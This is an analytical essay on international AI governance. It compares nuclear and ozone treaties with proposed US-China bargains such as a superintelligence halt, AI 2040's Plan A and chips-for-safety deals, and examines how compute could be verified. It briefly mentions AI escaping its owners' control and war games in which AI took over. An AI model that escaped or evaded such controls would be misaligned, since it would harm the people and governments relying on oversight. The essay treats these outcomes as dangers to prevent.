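Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they make, import and export. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) credits much of the protocol's success to measuring these amounts rather than the thickness of the ozone layer, which depends on many things besides one country's behaviour. Scientists can also detect CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

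Every country in the UN has joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals covered by its original controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

The protocol was also an unusually easy bargain. American officials estimated at the time that it would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. They put the benefits at $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, so restraint was the better choice for the United States whether or not it could trust others to do the same. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support a phase-out in 1988 and expected to sell the substitutes.

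### What went with success

| Agreement | What checkers could count | Independent checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Uranium and plants | Planned | Never adopted |
| NPT | Uranium and plutonium | Yes, but none on disarmament | In force, with nine nuclear states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very little | None | In force, after massive Soviet cheating |
| INF Treaty | Missiles | Until 2001 | 2,692 missiles destroyed, ended in 2019 |
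| New START | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Until 2020 | Expired in 2026 |
| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals | Measurements of the air | In force, with CFCs nearly gone |

Agreements worked best when they limited physical things that outsiders could count. Counting may not be why they worked, because governments are more willing to admit inspectors when they already want the limits. Gorbachev accepted checks that Stalin would have refused, even though missiles were no easier to count than uranium mines. But the history of the INF Treaty suggests that inspections matter in their own right, since the dispute that ended the treaty arose after inspections had stopped.

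The weaker side also needs a reason to sign. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries money and extra time to comply, and the 1987 treaty removed an American weapon that frightened the Soviet Union. By contrast, the Baruch Plan promised Moscow that America would disarm later. Hatz cites a study that attributes the plan's failure to the inequality between the two sides and argues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

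Agreements also benefit from a response to cheating that is milder than withdrawal. Under the Montreal Protocol, a committee first offers a country help to comply, and members can later restrict its trade. When Washington and Moscow accused each other of violations, they had a forum to argue in but few penalties other than suspension or withdrawal.

### How much of this carries over to AI

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that very little of the nuclear approach fits AI. Nuclear technology has one overwhelming strategic use, while AI has thousands of ordinary ones. People can copy AI models, but a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually.

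The first objection is weaker than it looks because, as RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out, the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear activities was never obvious either. Governments negotiated it, and most proliferation crises have been arguments about where it lay. One weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention is that its line depends on a laboratory's intentions. A limit on AI that depended on a company's intentions would have the same problem.

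Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Inspectors can count them, but smugglers have got around export controls, and better methods let the same chips do more. If governments capped compute at a tenth of what it takes to train a dangerous system, and better methods halved that requirement every year, the cap would stop working after about three years and four months. New START's warhead limit did not have this problem, because a warhead in 2026 does about as much damage as one in 2010.

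A limit on AI would therefore need frequent revision. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds them all without a new round of ratification. The United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI, but they could agree in advance on a formula that lowered the limit as methods improved.

Slow negotiation is also a problem, and quick agreements seem to depend on years of preparation. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate, including a Soviet walkout. The Montreal Protocol took nine months, but scientists had first warned about CFCs in 1974 and governments had signed a framework convention in 1985.

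Private ownership is less of an obstacle. Companies made CFCs, and governments bound those companies through domestic law, as the US Congress did by amending the Clean Air Act. An international limit can suit companies, because it stops foreign competitors from taking the business they give up. But DuPont, a CFC maker, had another product to sell. An AI company whose value depends on building ever stronger models may have nothing comparable, unless the limit leaves it free to sell less dangerous systems.

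If advanced AI might escape its owner's control, restraint could benefit a country even if it acted alone, as it did with CFCs, and that would be the best basis for a bargain. But governments would have to believe in the danger, and Hatz notes that experts don't agree about AI's risks the way people agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Even a proven danger may not persuade a government to stop. The Soviet Union kept making anthrax after the Sverdlovsk leak killed Soviet citizens.

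Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are worth little to a state that can already destroy its attacker after suffering a first strike, but that AI has no obvious point at which a state has enough. This makes it harder to find a stable balance where both sides could stop. But China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons in 1946, so a freeze would be less one-sided than the Baruch Plan.

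Leaving an AI agreement could also be much faster. When the INF Treaty ended, the United States had to develop new missiles to replace those it had destroyed. A country that left an AI agreement might only have to switch its chips back on. Three months' notice, as in the NPT, would give its rival little time to catch up. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee's idea of spreading nuclear plants evenly among countries might help. If both countries kept similar numbers of chips in monitored data centres, neither would gain a large head start by seizing its own.

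## What would each side give and get in a bargain over AI?

Keeping similar numbers of AI chips in the United States and China would make an agreement safer to enter, but America would lose much of its lead. Most proposed bargains have this problem. The proposals range from the two countries just exchanging information about safety to both of them stopping work on stronger AI, possibly for decades.

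### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Under it, countries would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no permission.

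Some models already in use took more computation to train than the limit would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another with that much computation. The limit is low because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous system.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can do about 10^15 useful operations per second in training with low-precision arithmetic, so 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A secret cluster of 1,600 would reach 10^24 in a week.

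Limits on training would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. By one estimate, the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP four years after the agreement began could produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold.

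Governments would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps anyone evade inspectors, but they would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The drafters think governments could watch for the banned research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it.

Each power would give up its chance to build superintelligence first and get assurance that the other had done the same. Neither could get that assurance by acting alone. The drafters estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before a company in another country caught up.

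An executive council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit other countries with power over AI. The council would be small so that few governments would have to agree to change the rules. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls and sanctions, and members could also disrupt a project heading for superintelligence.

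The drafters admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. The harm to markets matters for an argument that begins with financial stability. Investors have paid for data centres and AI companies because they expect ever stronger models, so a sudden halt could cause the crash in AI shares that Ferguson worries about. The drafters also describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would give investors more warning.

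Critics worry that governments could use a system for tracking chips and scientists to repress people. The drafters reply that superintelligence built under present conditions might leave between one and ten people in control of it, a much greater danger to freedom. That is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would still begin immediately and the benefit might never come.

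The halt has no end date. Leaders might lift it once researchers had solved safety problems reliably for years and governments had strong protection against misuse. It could also collapse much sooner, and because members would keep their chips, a country that left could start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would extend the delay before training could resume to perhaps a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use. The drafters chose to keep the chips and rely on inspections and enforcement.

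### Plan A: slower progress

In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was read by US Vice President JD Vance, among others, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Plan A* recommends a course of action for governments rather than forecasting what will happen. In it, American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but let AI keep improving in the meantime.

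Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, explained the plan's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Under a plan to buy time, governments would ban "intelligence explosions", in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself very quickly. Companies would pause for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up monitoring, then continue more slowly. They would pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts. Researchers would use those AIs to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. The pause would last as long as that work took.

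Research transparency would require companies to publish their training methods and what they do in their research data centres. Conversations with customers would stay private, and companies would not have to release their trained models.

**Wide diffusion.** Without secrets or sudden leaps, more companies and countries could catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo thinks this would make it harder for one company or president to use AI to seize power.

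**Reversibility.** Data centres would keep growing during the slowdown, which would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might have enough computing power by 2033 to get there in a month. Each power would therefore need a way to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began.

Kokotajlo would combine two methods so that each country could disable or destroy the other's AI chips without firing missiles at its home territory. The first is a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving a code from the rival country. The second is to build new data centres where the rival could seize them. The United States could put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China could put its own in Canada. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips before the enemy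 arrived.

Each government would regulate its own companies, and the two would settle disagreements by negotiation. Other countries that have large AI programmes or help make chips would join over a year or two.

Progress would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. The paper forecasts that the economy would roughly double every year in the 2030s, and that only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by 2036 or 2037. The government would support everyone else with a "citizen's dividend".

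*AI 2040* puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, quotes slightly lower odds from individual authors, of 3 to 15 per cent. He also cites their estimate of a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Even if something like Plan A happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

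That estimate helps to explain why Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to a complete shutdown. A 48 per cent chance of failure over ten years is about 6 per cent a year. If that yearly risk stayed the same, an agreement would have only a 14 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. A shutdown that needs decades to work would probably fail first, unless it proved more stable than Plan A. Kokotajlo says he might support a shutdown instead if he became convinced that one could last.

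### Who would keep the lead?

Dave Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that it would give Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the terms instead protected a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see the deal as containment. In his view, inspections can't make a bargain work when one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

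Supporters of Plan A describe its outcome differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that China would gain from "an enforced tie" because it is losing the race. Kokotajlo says that the United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout. Both can be true because the best American and Chinese models would be about equally capable, but the United States could run more copies of them.

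Whether Washington would accept this depends on how dangerous it thinks a race is. Suppose it values being the only country with the strongest AI at 10, a tie at 7, a Chinese victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It expects to win three out of four races that don't end in catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is d, racing is worth

(1 − d)(0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1) = 7.75(1 − d)

A tie under Plan A is worth 0.85 × 7 = 5.95, using Kokotajlo's 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and assuming the deal holds. Washington should prefer the deal only if it thinks d, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, is above 23 per cent. If Beijing has the same values and agrees that it would win only one race in four, racing is worth at most 3.25 to it. That is less than 5.95, so Beijing should accept the tie however small it thinks the danger of racing is.

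The two countries could also adjust the terms. If America stayed somewhat ahead, so that the deal was worth 8 to Washington and 6 to Beijing before allowing for catastrophe, Washington's threshold would fall to 12 per cent. Beijing would still do better under the deal than by racing. So Dave Friedman is right that a shared danger isn't enough for a deal, but a fairly modest change in the terms could make one possible.

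Beijing may not believe it is losing, however. If it also thought it had a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, it would have to put the risk of catastrophe above 34 per cent to accept those lopsided terms. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity, batteries, robots and many other industries. As a rising power, China might not sign one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect.

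Kokotajlo concedes much of this. He thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that waiting favours them and don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. He expects them to want a deal if they come to fear AI itself, or if they realise their shortage of chips will keep them behind. If China caught up instead, he says, the United States would have more reason to negotiate.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A longer lead would give Beijing more reason to make concessions. But it would also make racing more attractive to Washington, which might refuse terms it would have accepted with a shorter lead.

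Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies before it approaches China. He suggests that they use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He estimates that research and training now take about half. The change might slow American progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He expects China to gain only a little, because its companies copy so many American ideas. China would also see that the United States was willing to give up some progress for the sake of restraint.

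Neither government could easily carry out all of Plan A. Dave Friedman notes that private companies own America's laboratories and data centres, that Congress and the courts would have a say, and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct companies more easily but is poorly suited to publishing sensitive research or limiting the Communist Party's discretion. In his view, the plan assumes that each country will suddenly acquire the other's strengths.

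American companies would resist too. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rival researchers would be very good at spotting dangerous work if everyone could see it. It admits that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to comply. Kokotajlo thinks full transparency is probably the least likely part of his plan.

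### What if the two governments disagree?

In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators think the method is dangerous, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until both agree to ban the method.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a procedure, because each government would give the other the power to cripple its economy, with no rules for settling disputes before either used that power. It also suggests that any rule one side would accept would probably be unacceptable to the other. A reply from the Plan A side says that even unstructured negotiation would be better than the present situation, and invites critics to suggest something better.

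The two governments could keep a disputed method banned until both approve it. Each side would then have a veto, so neither could force the other to accept a risk. But a government could also withhold approval to extract concessions on trade or Taiwan, which would delay useful work.

Like the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, the threat to destroy data centres has no clear trigger, because experts often disagree about which AI projects are dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also gain by starting a round of destruction, because its rival would lose more. Dave Friedman adds that exposed data centres might tempt a frightened government to strike before it lost the chance.

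The opposite risk is that neither side would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. A country might then break the deal and race ahead with far more computing power than before. Luisa Rodriguez raised this worry, which came from the researcher Tom Davidson, when she interviewed Kokotajlo. He replies that carrying out the threat should do serious harm to the country that does it, so that governments use it only to stop something worse. He admits that the United States might bet that no one would carry it out.

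Davidson would stop the growth of data centres but let software keep improving. If that deal collapsed, a country would still need time to build more data centres. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable, but points out that nobody can uninvent a better algorithm. He also wants spare computing power because safer AI may need more of it.

His team has run about 100 war games on the future of AI. In about ten of them, both governments wanted something like Plan A from the start. Those games went much better on average, but some still failed. In roughly two, the governments cut computing power without being able to see how companies used it. They learned little about alignment, a new administration lifted the limits, and AI took over. In another, the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. The games are useful for finding the plan's weak points, but they can't show whether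 real governments would agree to it.

### What would Plan A leave running?

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that Plan A allows the most dangerous work to continue. If researchers can share ideas freely, one of them may publish an algorithm so efficient that it produces superintelligence on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then achieve very little. The commenter would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and punish anyone who spread the results.

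The project replies that its plan includes serious efforts to slow the improvement of algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant points out that, under the commenter's alternative, if the American and Chinese governments both knew such an algorithm and kept it secret, each could run it without the other finding out. Secrecy therefore makes it easier for the two governments to cheat each other, although it limits how many people can use a discovery.

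The disagreement is partly about how AI improves. If most progress needs huge amounts of computing power, Plan A could stop a dangerous line of research after outsiders notice it. If one clever idea could be enough, the institute's draft works better, because it restricts the research itself. The AI Futures Project calls a full shutdown "a serious proposal" that might be better than its own.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects on privacy grounds that governments would be able to read most of what passed through AI systems. Consumer services that keep no records could use at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. The limit would be 100 million for services with a weaker privacy guarantee and 100 billion for those with none. If people relied on AI for business, politics and personal advice, governments could watch nearly everything. The Plan A side answers that the plan would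 still work if it allowed much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse in an uncontrolled race.

### Chips for safety

Dave Friedman would start with narrow promises and concessions that either side could reverse. In one such deal, Washington would license more sales of American chips to China, and in return Beijing might require tests for dangerous abilities or open some data centres to inspectors. The US government could do its part without a treaty, because it already decides who may buy the chips.

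American policy has moved in both directions during 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its rules for selling certain chips to China. It had generally presumed that it would deny licenses for these sales, but it began to judge each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). This change was the background to the stalled sale of H200 chips.

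On 31 May the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026). Chinese companies could still use data centres in other countries to rent chips they couldn't legally buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes this gap, which the bureau moved to close in November.

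The bureau's new rule, published on 19 November, is meant to stop companies from avoiding the controls by using data centres in third countries (officially summarised in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*). It treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of them abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

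Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the chip research firm's work. The firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The bureau announced the rule the week Trump was due to visit China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within his administration over how to regulate foreign sales.

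The tightening gives Washington more to offer, since it can now license rentals as well as sales. But Beijing would be asked to make concessions for access that its companies had until November, and it might see that access as already its own.

Opponents of trading chips for safety say the United States would be giving up a lasting asset in return for promises. China could stop its safety tests the day after delivery and still use the chips for years. Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce this risk. If the United States sold 100,000 chips in ten equal batches and China broke its promise after the third, China would keep 30,000 chips but not receive the other 70,000. Renting out the chips would be safer still, because the owner could cut off access within hours, though Beijing would probably prefer to buy for the same reason.

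Matt Sheehan raises a different objection in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), arguing that AI safety is too complicated for a government to do well as a grudging concession. If Chinese officials only want looser chip controls, he thinks American officials should walk away.

Sheehan's point is persuasive for safety research, because a company can run the required tests without trying hard to find problems. It is weaker for actions that outsiders can check. Washington doesn't need to know why China has opened a data centre to inspectors, as long as the inspectors can get in. Dave Friedman includes conditional relief from export controls among the steps that could be worthwhile.

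An inventory of China's chips might be the most useful thing the United States could get from a bargain. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is roughly a million chips. Kokotajlo warns that smuggling could ruin a later agreement that both sides wanted, because even the Chinese government may not know where all the chips are and so could not prove that it was complying. He favours either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them. Washington could instead offer new licences in return for a register of the chips already in China, although smugglers would have to believe that coming forward would not get them punished.

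How much China would concede depends on how badly it needs American chips. If Huawei falls further behind Nvidia, as Anthropic forecasts, access to those chips will probably become more valuable to China. But China is increasingly using its own chips, which suggests that its need for American ones is shrinking, and Beijing may prefer weaker chips that Washington can't cut off.

### Sharing the benefits

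Other countries would want something in return for obeying limits that Washington and Beijing had negotiated. Under Plan A they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the resulting wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own.

Dave Friedman disagrees, and the chip supply chain is evidence for his view. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make chips or chipmaking equipment, so they could demand security guarantees, exemptions or technology before agreeing to limit sales.

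Countries without such leverage would depend more on generosity. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. If AI companies paid 1 per cent of that to the roughly 6.5 billion people outside the United States and China, each person would get about $60 a year. Ten per cent would give each person about $600, which would transform life in the poorest countries but make little difference in Europe.

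The larger problem is that the payments would come later, when the leading powers might no longer need anyone's cooperation. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that whoever holds the power can always do better by agreeing to cut everyone else out. A share in something physical would be harder to take away. If Mongolia hosted American data centres and owned part of them, it could threaten to shut them down. But it would also become a target in any conflict between the powers. Rodriguez thinks Canadians might protest the same role, and Kokotajlo proposes finding countries that want it.

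Washington and Beijing would also have to share growth. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one, which might frighten Beijing into breaking the agreement. Under Plan A, countries would limit growth to one doubling a year and trade permits for computing power. This would protect the balance between them, but the faster country would have to give up wealth it could easily have produced.

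If the payments stopped, poorer countries could refuse inspections or host companies that wanted to avoid the rules. That threat would matter only while advanced AI needed large numbers of chips, since the two powers could keep chips away from countries that left.

### A compact on extreme risks

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, has proposed a compact on extreme risks. An agreement limited to these risks would leave most of the competition unrestricted. Both governments could promise, for example, to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, or to stop companies from releasing models that could help terrorists make a new disease. Each would give up things it has little reason to want and get the same promise from the other.

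Such promises would be easier to keep than general limits on AI, because a government that broke them would endanger itself. The two governments could also decide everything by consensus without slowing ordinary business. If the compact failed, neither government would have lost its chips or its lead.

Deciding what counts as extreme is difficult because many dangerous abilities also have ordinary uses. A compact covering every system with such abilities would restrict much of the industry, while one covering only deliberate misuse would let companies go on building systems that might escape their control. A compact with no inspectors would also share the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention. Shared tests for a few specific abilities, which Dave Friedman also favours, would at least give both governments the same definition of danger.

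### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's own proposal, "AI safety in parallel", needs no treaty. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI, whatever the other did, because it considered this essential to its security. The two would warn each other about new dangers and share methods for detecting them. They could do this through the government dialogue on AI that they agreed to set up after the Beijing summit in May 2026, and through unofficial meetings on less sensitive subjects.

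The United States has more experience than China in testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. China has spent four years building detailed AI regulations, including registration and testing of models, labels for AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots. Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy China's controls on speech, but he thinks American officials could learn from how China's regulatory system works.

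Some safety methods also make a model more capable, and a test for a dangerous ability can show researchers how to create it. Sheehan would share methods that mostly improve safety. For example, he would probably want even an adversary to use a method that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Officials could discuss their general approach to testing where technical exchanges looked too risky.

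The talks would not require either side to believe the other's promises. American officials can often tell from a detailed conversation whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. This doesn't prove that the Chinese officials will act, but it would help Washington predict what they might do. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race.

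Under this approach, a country could test its models carefully and still race to build superintelligence. Sheehan accepts that the approach might not be enough, but he thinks binding agreements with real penalties are probably impossible now. If the talks broke down, each country would keep whatever it had learned and could continue its own safety work. The approach is therefore easy to start and hard to exploit, but it would do little for a government that is ready to hold back and needs to know that its rival will too.

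### Gains and losses

| Proposal | Washington | Beijing | AI companies | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt on superintelligence** | Gains assurance that China has stopped, but gives up its lead | Avoids an American victory, but accepts inspectors and gives up its own chance to win | Keep selling existing models, but can't train stronger ones | Face less danger from AI, but have little say over the rules |
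| **Plan A** | Gains time and keeps more computing power, but shares its methods | Gains methods and a near tie, but exposes its research | Keep growing, but lose their secrets and some freedom to expand | Gain access to AI and perhaps data centres, which could become targets |
| **Chips for safety** | Gains inspections or a register of chips, but strengthens a rival | Gains computing power, but depends more on American suppliers | Chip makers gain sales, while American AI developers face stronger rivals | May find it easier to buy chips, but face checks on resale |
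| **Benefit-sharing** | Gains wider support for limits, but gives up some income and growth | Gains protection from being left far behind, but also has to pay | Gain new markets, but pay part of their income | Gain money and access, but rely on promises that may not last |
| **Compact on extreme risks** | Lowers the risk of the worst accidents, but accepts some limits on military AI | Same as Washington | Face limits on a few dangerous abilities | Gain some protection without a share of the profits |
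| **Safety in parallel** | Learns how China manages risks, but may reveal useful methods | Learns American testing methods, but gets no extra chips | Gain better safety tests and face few new limits | Face a lower risk of accidents, but the race continues |

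## Could each side check that the other complies?

Washington and Beijing would need less trust to make a bargain if they could detect cheating early, but each government would have to let the other monitor it. Governments have often refused such monitoring, even when limits on weapons would have benefited both sides.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit their weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money, because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn how to attack the permitted ones. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. A state could remove that fear by opening its bases to inspectors, but states refuse because of what the inspectors would learn. An agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting side too much of a military advantage, and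 sometimes no level of inspection can do both.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 0.1 a year and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each year. Success would leave the cheater 5 better off than getting caught. A year of cheating is then worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. An agreement saves the cost of an arms race, and the other state can use up to 1 of that saving to reward compliance. The cheater loses the reward if its rival detects the programme, or if the programme succeeds and everyone sees the weapon. If t is the yearly chance of detection before success, complying pays when

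(0.1 + 0.9t) × 1 ≥ 0.4

so t must be at least 1/3. Spies and satellites with a 20 per cent chance of detection are not enough, but inspectors with a 50 per cent chance are. Now suppose that what the inspectors learn would make an attack worth 0.5 more to their own government. That government must keep an extra 0.5 of the saving, or it would do better to attack, so only 0.5 remains to reward compliance. The required chance of detection rises to 78 per cent, and the same inspectors can no longer make the agreement work.

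Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Governments can cite such fears to cover up cheating, but Iraq turned out to have no banned weapons programme. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

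*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that compliance is hardest to check when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. AI fits that description well. The same chips can train a translation program or a system that plans missile strikes, and the data centres hold trade secrets and private messages. An inspector with full access could also copy the model, which nobody can do with a missile. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to prove one fact, such as that no banned training took place, without revealing anything else.

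### Counting the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, both of which start with a list of chips. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a country declares obeys the rules, and that the country is not doing other large-scale work in secret.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking advanced chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Such centres are hard to find, and several can be used together on one model, but very few factories make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

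Each country would declare its chips, and auditors would compare the declaration with factory output and sales records. They would then track each new chip from the factory to a data centre. The audits would show roughly how many chips a country has and who owns them. They would reveal how many chips each company holds and some of its customers, but no models or data. Auditors could start soon, because the work depends more on serial numbers and ledgers than on new technology.

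Past attempts to control chips give reason for caution. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei violated American export controls by using shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips. Chips sold before an agreement would be harder to trace than chips made after it.

Negotiators would also have to decide which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers chips designed for AI and excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. It leaves open whether a country could also break an agreement by using a large number of those.

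A chip could help prove its location by answering coded messages from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server gets the answer within five thousandths of a second, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of that server. Delaying the answer can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

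This method reveals only a general location. Its weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because a smuggler who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes the method as novel but not invasive, and video inspections of data centres as relatively established but more invasive to set up. The paper recommends developing such checks for export controls first, so that governments could test them before a treaty depended on them.

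### Finding the data centres

Outsiders already find large data centres without their owners' help. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to estimate their computing power and electricity use. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, which still gives satellites plenty of time to spot the construction. Images can show that a site exists and roughly how big it is, but not which chips are inside or what they are computing. They reveal little that a rival could not learn in other ways.

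Small sites are harder to find. A data centre with a million chips needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. One with 5,000 chips needs about 7 megawatts, which would not look unusual for a factory.

### How much could a country hide?

Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040* to slow AI progress, relies on tracing nearly all AI chips. *AI 2040* estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the chip makers' customer records should lead to many of the others. The governments would move the chips to licensed sites and let each other's auditors install monitoring equipment.

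A model that its authors consider very uncertain gives an 80 per cent chance that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power if it started a year before the deal. This assumes that the United States carries out its part of the plan competently. A longer negotiation would give China more time to hide chips.

The percentage also depends on whose computing power is counted. If China had a tenth of the world's computing power, hiding 1.4 per cent of the world's total would mean hiding 14 per cent of its own.

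Suppose a country hides 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power, and declared projects use 20 per cent of the rest for research. The declared projects then have

0.20 × 98.5 / 1.5 ≈ 13

times as much computing power as the hidden one. A training run that took them a month would take the hidden project more than a year. If the declared data centres doubled in size every year while the hidden stock stayed the same, the ratio would pass 100 after three years.

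The cheater's one advantage is that it can ignore limits that the declared projects obey. Even so, Plan A calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten.

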